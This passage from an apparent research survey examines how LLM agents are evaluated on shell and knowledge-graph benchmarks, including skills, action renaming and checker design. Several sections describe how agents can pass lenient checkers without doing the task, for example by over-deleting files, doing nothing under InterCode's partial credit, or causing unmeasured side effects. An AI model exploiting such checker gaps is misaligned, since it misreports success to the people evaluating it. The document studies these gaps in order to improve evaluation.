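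*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to label each task with the skills it needs, and then to judge, for pairs of tasks, whether practice on one would help with the other. Unlike the harmonic mean, which gives the same value in both directions, this judgment can show that an easy task prepares an agent for a hard one but not the reverse. People agreed with the model on 89% of 400 sampled judgments, and two annotators accepted an average of 92.6% of the labels they checked on 50 tasks.

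But these labels are phrases, so someone has to decide when two phrases mean the same skill. Guan and colleagues tried two automatic methods. Only 18% of the pairs that at least one method treated as equivalent were treated as equivalent by both. Command names are much easier to match but give less information about the ability behind them.

### Free Bash, 29 commands and seven tools

Liu and colleagues allow almost any Bash code in AgentBench's shell tasks, and later projects kept this freedom but changed how the agent asks for code to be run. The prompt in *AgentRL* (2025) replaces the original text format with function calls, including separate functions for finishing and answering. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) gives the agent only two tools, one for running Bash and one for submitting an answer, so the agent presumably has to submit an answer even when its task was to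 change the machine.

LifelongAgentBench has a narrower stated limit. Zheng and colleagues state that they restrict the agent to the 29 commands during a task, but they describe no mechanism that enforces this. OpenJarvis, which aims to reproduce their protocol faithfully, documents how it passes the agent's commands to the container and mentions no filter. In *SkillMAS* (2026), a prompt for LifelongAgentBench's shell tasks tells the agent to check its work with commands such as `test`, `stat`, `getent` and `readlink`, none of which is among the 29. This suggests that neither OpenJarvis nor SkillMAS enforces the limit, though the original LifelongAgentBench software might.

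The limit would also be hard to enforce. A filter that checked only the first word of each command would miss programs started by other programs, and `find`, `awk` and `vi` can all start any program on the machine. Removing unlisted programs from the container would be stricter, but the evaluation script may need some of them. Strict enforcement would also penalise careful agents, since `stat` is a natural way to check a file's permissions.

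In graph tasks, agents can use only the seven tools the environment accepts. The labels are therefore nearly the same as the action set, and a question's skill list describes fairly well what any successful agent has to do. In a shell, by contrast, an agent could solve the `devteam` task with a single Python script, if Python is installed, without typing any of the eight commands in the task's skill list.

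### When the action names change

Trajectory-SFT trains a model to imitate recorded runs, usually those of a stronger model. It often raises benchmark scores, but an agent could improve either because it understands the tools better or because it has memorised their names and how to call them. If an agent has learned to use its tools, renaming them should make little difference as long as their descriptions stay the same. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 environments from AgentBench and another collection, AgentGym.

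Gu, Li and colleagues ran each environment with its original action names and then with two sets of new ones. One set used synonyms and the other used meaningless symbols. The tasks, the observations and the effect of each action stayed the same, and the prompt still explained what every action did. If $s_0$ is the original score and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores with new names, the average change is

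$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0.$$

The table shows results for AgentBench's shell and graph tasks, with the two renamed scores averaged. The last four models were trained on runs from AgentBench.

| Model | Shell, original | Shell, renamed | Graph, original | Graph, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.0 | 39.3 | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 14.6 | 28.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9 | 28.9 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
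| AgentLM-7B | 9.0 | 5.2 | 22.3 | 15.7 |
| AgentLM-14B | 14.6 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 23.2 |
| AgentLM-70B | 22.2 | 17.7 | 35.4 | 26.7 |
| Agent-FLAN | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The effect is clearest on the graph tasks. GPT-3.5 and AgentLM-70B score almost the same with the original names but about 20 points apart with new ones. All three AgentLM models lost points under both sets of new names. Agent-FLAN's score hardly changed, but it was already so low that it could not fall much.

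The shell results are less clear. The AgentLM models lost between 4 and 8 points, but GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, lost 7. GPT-3.5 gained almost 10 points from one of the two sets of names, so scores can move several points in either direction without any memorised interface. Renaming also changes less in a shell, where it affects the words for running code or submitting an answer but not commands such as `chmod` and `grep`.

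Another weakness of these comparisons is that the AgentLM models are based on Llama 2 and may simply be worse at following unfamiliar instructions. The AgentGym experiments avoid this problem by testing the same model before and after training. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the original interface from 46 to 51, but lowered its average score with new action names from 49.5 to 37. Gu, Li and colleagues found that trained agents sometimes kept calling actions by their old names after those names had stopped working.

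If a model was trained on AgentBench runs, its AgentBench score is therefore hard to interpret, especially since different projects now use different prompts and action names for the same shell tasks. The test is easy to add because it needs no new tasks or checkers.

### Written skills and success on terminal tasks

A written skill advises the agent on how to use its available actions but doesn't change what those actions are. In *SkillsBench*, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and optionally scripts, templates or reference material. Agents work on 87 tasks in eight domains through a terminal in a container. Each model attempts every task three times without skills and three times with the task's skills. The container and tests are the same in both conditions, so the difference in success measures what the skills contribute.

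Contributors had to use skills that existed independently of the benchmark, because a skill that contained the answer would make this comparison worthless. An automatic check rejected any skill that revealed file names, expected outputs or commands from the reference solution. The instruction doesn't mention the skills, so the agent has to find and open them itself. It usually does, and many of the remaining failures happen after it has opened the right skill.

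Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Because a strong agent has less room to improve, *SkillsBench* also reports the share of the remaining failures that skills remove:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{1 - p_{\text{without}}}.$$

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so $g = 19.7/53.2 \approx 37\%$. The gain also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands.

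Software engineering, probably the domain closest to the shell tasks in AgentBench, had one of the smallest gains, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Natural science had the largest, from 42.0% to 70.8%. *SkillsBench* attributes the difference to training data, which covers software well but has less on specialised procedures such as scientific signal processing. By this reasoning, a written guide to `chmod` and `groupadd` would help a current model very little.

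The average gain is also likely to be higher than on arbitrary terminal tasks, because the developers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Each task also comes with suitable skills, whereas a real user's agent may have to choose from a large library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) makes this second criticism and proposes comparing agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a skill chosen automatically from a library, but so far it reports no results.

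### Skills that agents write themselves

Good skills take experts time to write, so several projects have tested whether agents can produce their own. In *SkillsBench*, three agents wrote skills with Anthropic's Skill Creator and then attempted the tasks with them. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some confidently wrote skills that were wrong.

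The agent gets more help in *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026). It searches documentation, code repositories and other web pages for knowledge, and writes up to four skills. A separate session of the model then writes practice tests based on facts it can look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The agent revises its skills until they pass, for up to three rounds. It never sees the benchmark's own tests, and a filter removes the benchmark's name from its searches. The table compares the agent's success rates on *SkillsBench* using these skills and skills from other sources, for all tasks and for software tasks alone.

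| Source of the skills | Opus 4.6, all | Opus 4.6, software | GPT-5.2, all | GPT-5.2, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 32.6% | 25.0% | 33.2% |
| The model, in one pass | 23.9% | 37.9% | 32.2% | 48.4% |
| Skill Creator | 34.7% | 51.3% | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 59.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| People | 44.5% | 38.8% | 44.8% | 42.5% |

Across all tasks, OpenSkill comes close to matching human-written skills. On software tasks it outperforms them, but with GPT-5.2 it barely beats skills that the model wrote in one pass without looking anything up. The other methods had no web access, so these figures don't show how much of OpenSkill's advantage comes from its skills rather than from search. Its skills are also written for the specific task the agent is tested on, while human-written skills are meant to cover a whole class of problems.

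Skill Creator helped both models here but lowered success in *SkillsBench*'s own experiment, which used different models and tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that successive papers used versions of the benchmark with 85, 86 and 87 tasks, and that some tasks with the same name had new instructions or skills. So scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Skill Creator's effect may also depend on whether writing the skill uses up part of the effort available for the task.

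*SkillLearnBench* (2026) uses tasks chosen because agents can't solve them reliably without a skill. Even on these tasks, the best automatic method produced only about 45% of the improvement that human-written skills did. It worked better on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure than on open-ended ones, where learned skills could make the agent perform worse.

An agent that keeps its skills from one task to the next might do better, because it can correct them. In *ContinualSkillBench*, an agent works through 100 tasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task it receives feedback and may write or revise skills for later use. This raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain, compared with starting afresh each time. But a third condition, in which the agent kept the earlier tasks and feedback in its prompt without writing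 any skills, did just as well. Averaging the scores for two models in three domains gives:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 0.465 |
| Earlier tasks and feedback in the prompt | 0.569 |
| The agent maintains written skills | 0.568 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the feedback, and some of it may come only from learning the expected form of an answer. GPT-5.3-Codex's exact-match score in healthcare rose from 0.32 to 0.86 with skills, and by the same amount without them. The tasks most like a terminal benchmark are those that a script checks by inspecting files or the state of the environment. In each of the five domains, Claude Opus 4.7 scored exactly the same on these tasks whether or not it could build up skills. There are few such tasks, and its score in office work was already perfect, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Guan and colleagues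 also found that GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

Few experiments apply written skills to Linux administration. In *SkillMAS*, agents developed skills on LifelongAgentBench's shell tasks, such as a skill for setting up group-owned files and another for checking work the way an evaluation script would. The best version solved 78 of the 100 tasks used to select it but only 63 of the next 100, so some of the skills, or the choice of that version, fitted the first 100 tasks too closely.

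Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Acting*, used the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B. Their system, LifeSkill, writes a skill after a failed attempt, tries the task again with it, and then trains the model on the successful attempts with the skill removed from the prompt. Shell accuracy rose from 44% to 64%, and graph accuracy from 27% to 32%. But training also changed the model's weights, and the model reached 53% on the shell tasks when trained without any written skills. The second attempts may also have contributed to the gains, if the reported accuracy includes them.

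Some of Mao and colleagues' comparison methods isolate the effect of written guidance somewhat better because they don't change the model's weights. AWM, which stores workflows from earlier runs and adds them to the prompt, reached 56% on the shell tasks. Reasoning Bank, another memory method, reached 45%, about the same as the unaided model.

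## Judging the end state of a machine

When an agent changes a machine, the checker has to judge the machine's end state, whereas an answer to a question gives it only a short text to compare. The end state includes every file, account, installed package, setting and running process at the moment the agent stops. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how well agents take over work that another agent left unfinished. To record the state the first agent left, its software replays that agent's commands in a fresh Terminal-Bench container, then saves a checkpoint of the container's running processes as well as its files.

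A task specifies only a small part of the machine's end state. In the `devteam` task, that part is a group with three members, a directory that only the group can access, and a log. Some differences in the rest of the machine are harmless, such as timestamps and process numbers, which vary from run to run. Others matter even though no instruction mentions them. For example, a person who asks for a new group also expects the existing groups to remain.

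A task can have many correct end states. Let $D$ be the set of these states, and $C$ the set that the checker accepts. The checker wrongly rejects states in $D \setminus C$ (those in $D$ but not in $C$) and wrongly accepts states in $C \setminus D$. Making a checker stricter shrinks $C$, which tends to reduce wrong acceptances and increase wrong rejections.

### Scripts, checksums and reference machines

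Benchmarks use four main methods, and each has typical errors:

| Method | Correct results it may reject | Wrong results it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| A script that tests chosen facts and exits with 0 if all hold | Results in a form or place its author didn't expect | Damage to anything the script doesn't test |
| A checksum of a file | Files with different spacing or order, or with timestamps inside | Files with the wrong owner or permissions |
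| A comparison with a machine or directory changed by the reference commands | Harmless differences in the compared part | Damage outside the compared part, and copies of the reference's mistakes |
| A suite of tests, as in Terminal-Bench | Formats or behaviour that the instruction left open | Faults in cases that no test covers |

A file's checksum, like AgentBench's hash of a database table, changes if a single character does. Comparing checksums works well when only one exact content is correct, as for a copied file, but badly for Case 13 in LifelongAgentBench, where the agent must make eight edits to the configuration of Nginx, a web server. Nginx ignores indentation, so two correct files can have different checksums. Two backup archives of the same files can also differ, because an archive normally records when each file last changed. The small files in which many servers store their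 process number can differ too.

InterCode compares whole file systems. Yang and colleagues run the agent's commands in one container and the reference command in another, and use the version-control program Git to list the files that each side added, changed or deleted. Let $A_{fs}$ and $G_{fs}$ be the agent's list and the reference list, and $A_{out}$ and $G_{out}$ the latest printed outputs. With $m$ for the number of changes that appear in only one list, the reward is

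$$R = 0.34\,\text{sim}(A_{out}, G_{out}) + 0.33\,(1 - \text{erf}(m)) + 0.33\,\frac{c}{|A_{fs} \cap G_{fs}|}.$$

The first term measures how similar the words in the two outputs are. The second penalises missing and unnecessary changes, using the error function erf, which rises from 0 towards 1. In the third, $c$ is the number of files on both lists whose checksums match. If the lists have nothing in common, the fraction counts as 1. Yang and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily. They wanted the reward to give some credit for partly correct work, but only a reward of 1 counts towards the success rate.

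The partial credit can be misleading. Suppose the reference command edits one file and prints nothing. An agent that makes the same edit but leaves a scratch file behind has $m = 1$. Since erf(1) is about 0.84, its reward is $0.34 + 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.72$. An agent that does nothing also has $m = 1$, and it gets the full third term because the lists have nothing in common. If the software treats two empty outputs as identical, its reward is also 0.72.

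The formula also misses most changes to permissions, although Yang and colleagues give setting permissions as an example of what their instructions cover. Git records a file's contents and whether it is executable, but not its owner or who may read it, and a checksum covers only the contents. If the task is to stop other users from reading a file, neither method detects the change, so an agent that does nothing can match the reference exactly.

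Comparing account files can instead reject a correct result. If an agent adds the three users to `devteam` in a different order from the reference, the group has the same members, but `/etc/group` lists them in a different order, so the file's checksum doesn't match.

A simpler version of this method keeps only a directory of correct files. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) introduces ShellOps, a set of 1,624 shell tasks about files. In 162 of them the agent edits files, and in another 708 it must both print an exact output and produce a file. In one such task, shown on the web page *Terminal benchmark task inspection*, the agent must write the identifiers of certain devices from a list to a file, one per line, and print how many there are. The checker has a directory with the correct files and requires the printed output to be exactly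 "2", so an agent that prints "2 devices" fails. The instruction doesn't specify the order of the identifiers, so if the checker compares the files character by character, it also rejects a correct file that lists the two identifiers in the other order.

### How often comparisons of commands go wrong

Before agents had shells to work in, researchers studied the narrower problem of deciding whether two Bash commands are functionally equivalent, meaning they do the same job. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) gives three commands that list everything in a folder and its subfolders: `tree`, `ls -R` and `find -print`. All three are correct, but `tree` draws a diagram, `ls -R` groups the names by folder, and `find` prints one full path per line.

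The paper suggests running both commands and comparing the results, as Lin and colleagues do, and adds that the test files should suit each command. Otherwise a wrong command could pass by luck. For example, in a folder where every file is large, a command that lists all files gives the same output as one that lists only large files. The paper also warns that side effects are hard to measure and compare.

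*Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) builds a separate container environment for each test. Each test includes a command known to satisfy the request, and the developers rerun that command whenever they change anything. Like AgentBench's filter, this check catches tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept incorrect work.

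Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, measured both kinds of error. They prepared 300 instructions, each with two different commands that carry it out. They made non-equivalent pairs by matching each command with one written for another instruction. They tested several methods on the 300 equivalent and 300 non-equivalent pairs.

To compare such methods, *VerifierBench* (2026) adds the percentage of correct results that a checker accepts to the percentage of wrong results that it rejects, then subtracts 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The table gives this score for four of the methods. The third and fourth columns follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Westenfelder and colleagues report.

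| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the two commands | 51% | 100% | 51 |
| Run both and compare the words in their outputs, as in InterCode | 65% | 99% | 64 |
| Run both and compare the outputs with a text-embedding model | 83% | 97% | 80 |
| Run both and have GPT-4 compare the outputs | 91% | 99% | 90 |

InterCode's method rejects about 105 of the 300 correct commands, partly because correct outputs can be formatted differently. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both print a folder's disk usage, but the first gives a plain number and the second uses readable units, so their outputs share few words. InterCode itself is probably stricter than the table suggests, because Westenfelder and colleagues accepted any similarity of at least 0.75, while Yang and colleagues require identical outputs for success.

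The high rejection rates for wrong commands are less informative, because a command written for a different instruction usually does something completely different and is easy to reject. The experiment doesn't show how often the methods accept a near miss, such as setting permissions to 660 instead of 600.

Westenfelder and colleagues also checked all 224 instruction–command pairs in InterCode's Bash data by hand. They found errors in 102 pairs, and another 11 were duplicates. In 67 pairs, the reference command either didn't run or didn't do what the instruction said, which no method of comparison can make up for. They also fixed a bug in the script that resets the two containers. The bug had made the agent's file system diverge from the reference one.

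### Requirements that leave little trace

Targeted scripts avoid many of these problems but are hard to write well, as LifelongAgentBench's sample tasks show. Zheng and colleagues print eight shell tasks without their evaluation scripts, so the checkers discussed here for those tasks are hypothetical.

In Case 11, the agent has to create three files in `/tmp` with mode 600 and use `sleep` to wait one second after creating each. A script can easily test whether the files exist and have the right mode. The delays show up only in the timestamps, which should be at least a second apart. But an agent that creates one file per turn may leave longer gaps without using `sleep`, because the model takes time to write each reply. The delay after the third file doesn't even affect the timestamps. A checker could look for `sleep` among the agent's commands, but that would be scoring the process, not the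 end state. The delays have no obvious purpose except to add `sleep` to the task's skill list, so it would be simplest to drop them.

Case 17 has a similar problem that better set-up commands could solve. The agent must append "Backup completed" to `/logs/backup.log`, but the set-up commands create this log as an empty file. Appending a line to an empty file gives the same result as overwriting it, so an agent that would have erased earlier entries still passes. If the log already had one entry, a script could test for both lines.

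### Checkers that test too little

In Case 12, the agent has to make the user `webadmin` the owner of everything in `/var/webapp` and set directories to mode 750 and files to 640, including hidden ones. The shell's wildcard `*` normally skips hidden files and directories, whose names start with a dot. The set-up commands create three files: `public/index.html`, `private/.env` and `private/.cache/temp.dat`. The pattern `/var/webapp/*/*` matches only the first. If both the agent and the checker rely on this pattern, the agent leaves the other two files unchanged and still passes.

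A better script could search for violations with `find`, which does include hidden files:

```
test -z "$(find /var/webapp ! -user webadmin)" &&
test -z "$(find /var/webapp -type d ! -perm 750)" &&
test -z "$(find /var/webapp -type f ! -perm 640)"
```

The first line searches for anything that doesn't belong to `webadmin`, the second for directories with the wrong mode, and the third for files with the wrong mode. Each line passes if the search prints nothing. But `webadmin` doesn't exist when the task begins, and if the agent never creates it, the first search fails with an error message and prints no results. An agent that sets all the permissions but never creates the user or changes the owner would therefore pass. All three lines would also pass if the agent had deleted the whole directory. The script should also test that the user exists and that the three files are still there.

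In Case 15, the agent has to remove two files from `/tmp/cleanup`, delete all empty directories inside it and make sure that `/tmp/cleanup` itself exists. A script that follows the instruction closely might be:

```
test ! -e /tmp/cleanup/file1.tmp &&
test ! -e /tmp/cleanup/dir1/file2.tmp &&
test -z "$(find /tmp/cleanup -mindepth 1 -type d -empty)" &&
test -d /tmp/cleanup
```

The set-up commands also create `dir2/file3.log`, which the agent should leave alone. The table shows the script's result for five end states, with and without a fifth line that tests whether this log still exists.

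| End state | Task done? | Four lines | Five lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | No | Fail | Fail |
| The two files removed, `dir1` left empty | No | Fail | Fail |
| The two files and `dir1` removed | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Everything inside `/tmp/cleanup` removed | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| `/tmp/cleanup` itself removed | No | Fail | Fail |

The four-line script gives the right result for the untouched machine and for the reference solution, the two states that a benchmark's developers are most likely to try. The mistake appears only when someone tests the script on a machine where the agent has done too much.

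### Checkers that test too exactly

Case 14 requires mode 775 for directories, and also the setgid bit for the project directory. This bit makes new files in a directory belong to the directory's group. In numeric form it adds a 2 at the front, so the correct mode for the project directory is 2775. A script that tests for exactly "775" there rejects an agent that followed the instruction and accepts one that forgot the setgid bit. For the subdirectories, the script should accept 775 or 2775, because setting the bit there is sensible but not required.

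The set-up for this task may also be broken. As printed, it creates one directory called `assets,logs` and then tries to put files in `assets` and `logs`, which don't exist. The paper probably lost a pair of braces in typesetting. If the released task has the same error, the project contains no files when the agent starts, and a test that all files have mode 660 passes automatically.

In Case 16, the `devteam` task, the agent must "generate a log file with group details". The instruction doesn't specify the file's location, its name or which details to include. A script that checks only for `/var/devteam_projects/group.log` would reject an agent that writes `/var/log/devteam.log`. Searching the whole machine for a file that contains `devteam` would accept every agent that creates the group, because that name appears in `/etc/group`. Searching only for names that end in `.log` would miss `devteam_info.txt`.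 The instruction leaves too much open for any script to fully solve this problem, but adding a path to the instruction would solve it.

The requirement that the directory be "accessible only to the group" is also vague, but a script can check it. Modes 770 and 2770 both fit, and 750 does if reading counts as access. A script would accept all three if it tested that other users have no permissions and that the group can at least enter and read the directory.

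### What audits of Terminal-Bench found

Terminal-Bench shows that such errors occur even in a carefully reviewed benchmark. The developers of version 2.0 had people and language models review its tasks before release. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind version 2.1, nevertheless found a disagreement between the instruction and the tests in 16 of the 28 tasks that needed repair. The audit compared pass rates for 19 combinations of model and harness before and after the repairs:

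| Task | Parts repaired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instruction, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | Instruction, memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instruction, environment, tests, resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `query-optimize` | Instruction, time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
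| `overfull-hbox` | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across the repaired tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* attributes these gains to repairs centred on the tests, but it lists no change to the tests for `torch-tensor-parallelism`. The two polyglot tasks are the clearest evidence of overly strict tests, because only their tests changed and most agents had apparently been solving them before the repairs.

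The last two rows show the opposite effect. In `query-optimize`, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction omitted this requirement until the repair added it. In `overfull-hbox`, a faulty build had left the tests without a correct result to compare against, so they accepted work that the repaired version rejects.

When an instruction and its tests disagree, developers can change either one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, an earlier corrected edition from the AI company Z.ai, changed the instructions of 11 tasks to state what the tests check. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* favors changing the tests because telling the agent what they expect can give away part of the solution. This is clearly better for Case 14, where the instruction is already precise. Case 16 can be fixed only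 by changing the instruction, and naming the log file gives away nothing important.

Language models can help find such errors, but they miss many. The automated part of the audit flagged 71.4% of the tasks the developers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired. Its agents had some of the same evidence the developers used, so both figures may be lower on a new benchmark.

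The tests can also be too lenient. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prepared several end states for each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task by running all, part or none of the reference solution, and by corrupting single output files after a complete run. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered states, of which 15 were identical in effect to the correct result and 29 were wrong. Running the reference solution, the usual check on a benchmark's tests, therefore leaves many gaps in them undetected. These figures don't give the error rate for real agents, whose mistakes may look quite different from a corrupted file.

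To test whether their prepared states were varied enough, Zhang and colleagues also removed one check at a time from a task's tests and looked for a state whose verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the states can't be used to tell whether that check works. They kept 33 of the 66 tasks for their main experiment. On 22 of the others, the reference solution failed the task's tests, which they attributed to their set-up rather than the benchmark.

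In that experiment, coding agents wrote checkers for tasks without seeing the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, the best method's agreement with the official verdicts was 0.47 after correction for chance. The agents often failed to deliver a working checker, and the checkers they did deliver erred mostly by rejecting correct work. Machine-written checkers, such as those in the synthetic training sets of 2026, may therefore reject many correct solutions.

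### Damage that the task never mentions

Even a checker that tests every requirement in the instruction can miss changes that nobody requested. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) studied this in two benchmarks about everyday apps and web forms. It starts from a benchmark's reference solution and makes one deliberate change, such as adding an unrequested action. In one task that requires three requests, a run that also sent a duplicate got the same score as the correct run until someone added a test for the number of requests. The checker for web forms passed all 36 runs that filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned.

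These benchmarks don't use a shell, but a shell script that tests only the requested facts has the same weakness. In the `devteam` task, such a script would pass an agent that left out the `-a` in `usermod -aG` and so replaced a user's existing groups instead of adding `devteam` to them. To catch this, the set-up commands could give `user1` a second group, and the script could test that `user1` still belongs to it. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer programming tasks, similarly combines tests for the new work with tests that pass before the agent starts and must still pass afterwards.

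*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) scores harm separately from success. It adds a test for one specific harm, such as deleted files or widened permissions, to shell tasks that already have a correctness test. An agent can complete the task and still count as having caused harm. The harm test checks only the final state, so it misses any harm the agent later undid. It also misses every harm except the one it was written for, so the reported harm rates are probably too low.

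*V³AST-Bench* (2026) avoids the first limitation by using records of events as well as the final state. Harm that the records establish counts even if the agent later repaired the damage. If the software fails to collect the evidence, the result stays unresolved, because missing evidence doesn't show that the agent acted safely. Agents sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task, and a record of events can help reveal this too.

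### Durability and clean-up

A machine may be in the right state when the agent stops but not stay that way. For example, an agent might fix a network setting on the running system without saving it in the configuration file, so the fault returns after a restart. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests some repairs at several points. Its 12 system-administration tasks include recovering a damaged database and restoring a storage cluster. Depending on the task, the checker examines the system immediately, keeps it under load for a while, restarts it, or looks for anything the agent should have removed.

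They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task and sorted the individual checks by purpose:

| Purpose of the check | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The repair works | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three rows cover different tasks, so we can't conclude from them that about a tenth of working repairs fail to last. All the clean-up results come from two tasks. In one, which involves a job-scheduling system, agents passed 44% of the clean-up checks. In the other, agents had to restore trust between servers after one of them had been rebuilt. Gao and colleagues based this task on a real incident at a university computing centre. The best attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks, restoring access to the data but leaving a marker that the incident was still open. Only one of 54 attempts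 removed the marker.

Other agents repaired the trust between the servers but left another server unreachable. A test of the repair alone would have passed them. Gao and colleagues' checker credited the repair but also recorded the damage, because it tested whether clients could still retrieve data through the whole system.

The result for the incident marker is harder to interpret. Agents may have stopped as soon as the service looked healthy, as Gao and colleagues believe. But a pass rate close to zero can also mean that the tests require something the instruction doesn't make clear, as several Terminal-Bench tasks did before their repair. The administrators at the computing centre consider an incident unfinished until someone closes it. An agent can meet that standard reliably only if the instruction mentions it or the agent can discover it from the machine. One attempt succeeded, so the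 task was possible, but the requirement may still have been unclear.

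## Judging the answer to a knowledge-graph question

A graph agent doesn't change the database, so the checker only has to compare the set that the agent's final variable refers to with the recorded set. This is much simpler than checking the state of a machine after a shell task. But the question, the graph or the recorded answer can be faulty, and then a match doesn't show that the agent's answer is correct.

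### Three scores for one set

Besides F1 and exact match, Liu and colleagues report a third score for AgentBench's graph questions. Executability is 1 if the agent's calls produce any set of answers at all, and 0 otherwise. When the recorded answer is a single entity, the scores are:

| Agent submits | F1 | Exact match | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|
| That entity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten entities, including it | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
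| A hundred entities, including it | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Three other entities | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the record has one entity and an agent submits $n$ entities including the right one, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, so each extra entity lowers the score. An agent that returns one right entity when the record has ten gets 0.18, the same score as an agent that submits ten entities when only one is right.

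An agent can get a perfect executability score without reading the question, by listing the relations of an entity it was given, following any of them and submitting the result, #0. The score makes more sense for systems that write a whole query at once, because the query may fail to run. For an agent with tools, high executability and low F1 would suggest that it finishes its episodes but chooses the wrong relations.

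The partial credit F1 gives depends on the last operation. An agent that finds all ten entities a question asks for, plus one that doesn't belong, gets an F1 of 0.95. If the question asks how many there are, the same agent answers 11 instead of 10 and gets 0. A superlative can have the same effect, because the wrong entity can become the maximum.

LifelongAgentBench gives a reward of 0 or 1. OpenJarvis lists exact set match and F1 as the original metrics, and since the reward is binary, success presumably requires the exact match.

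Many other graph benchmarks use a more lenient score called Hits@1. *Delegate or Pay* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026) describes how the code of Think-on-Graph, an earlier graph agent, computes it. The code compares text and counts an answer as correct if it equals a recorded name, contains one or is part of one. A list of ten names that includes one correct name therefore gets 1 under Hits@1, but 0.18 under F1 and 0 under exact match. The code also counts an empty answer as a match, presumably because an empty string is part of every string. Terrenzi and Ayvaz corrected this before running their comparison.

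### What a match has to assume

Let $G$ be the graph, $L$ the logical form behind a question, and $L(G)$ the set that it returns. The checker tests whether the agent's set $\hat{A}$ equals $L(G)$. To conclude that the agent answered the question, we need three more premises:

1. $L$ asks the same thing as the English question.
2. $G$ is accurate and complete enough for $L(G)$ to be the true answer.
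3. The agent's calls also ask what the question asks, and didn't reach the right set by coincidence.

Failing an agent because its answer set differs from $L(G)$ also requires assuming that no other reasonable reading of the question gives a different set. Each of these assumptions is false for some published questions.

### A yes-or-no question with a set for an answer

Case 26 in LifelongAgentBench asks: "is a model of opel super 6 related to a eagle talon?" The ground-truth sequence that Zheng and colleagues print has nine calls. Leaving out the four that list relations, they are:

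| Call, with shortened names | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_neighbors(Opel Super 6, automotive_class)` | #0, the car's class |
| `get_neighbors(#0, examples)` | #1, all models in that class |
| `get_neighbors(Eagle Talon, related_models)` | #2, a set of records about related models |
| `get_neighbors(#2, related_model)` | #3, the related models themselves |
| `intersection(#1, #3)` | #4, the answer |

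These calls find models that are in the same class as the Opel Super 6 and related to the Eagle Talon. The English question is different because it doesn't mention a class, so an agent has to guess that link to get the recorded set.

The agent can't answer "yes" or "no" either, since it has to submit a variable. It might treat a non-empty set as "yes". GrailQA includes only logical forms that have an answer, so by this convention the recorded answer is "yes". But the Opel Super 6 is a German car of the 1930s and the Eagle Talon is an American coupé of the 1990s, so the sensible answer to the English question is "no".

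Case 26 can also mislead an agent for a reason unrelated to its wording. Freebase stores facts with several parts through unnamed intermediate nodes, which Terrenzi and Ayvaz call records. The variable #2 seems to be a set of these records. An agent that mistakes them for the related models and intersects #2 with #1 gets an empty result, even though it followed the right link from the Eagle Talon.

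Gu and colleagues found a 5.6% rate of mismatches in GrailQA. At that rate, about 22 of LifelongAgentBench's 396 graph questions would be faulty. The true number may be higher, because LifelongAgentBench has a larger share of long questions than GrailQA, and these are probably harder to paraphrase.

### What audits of the answers found

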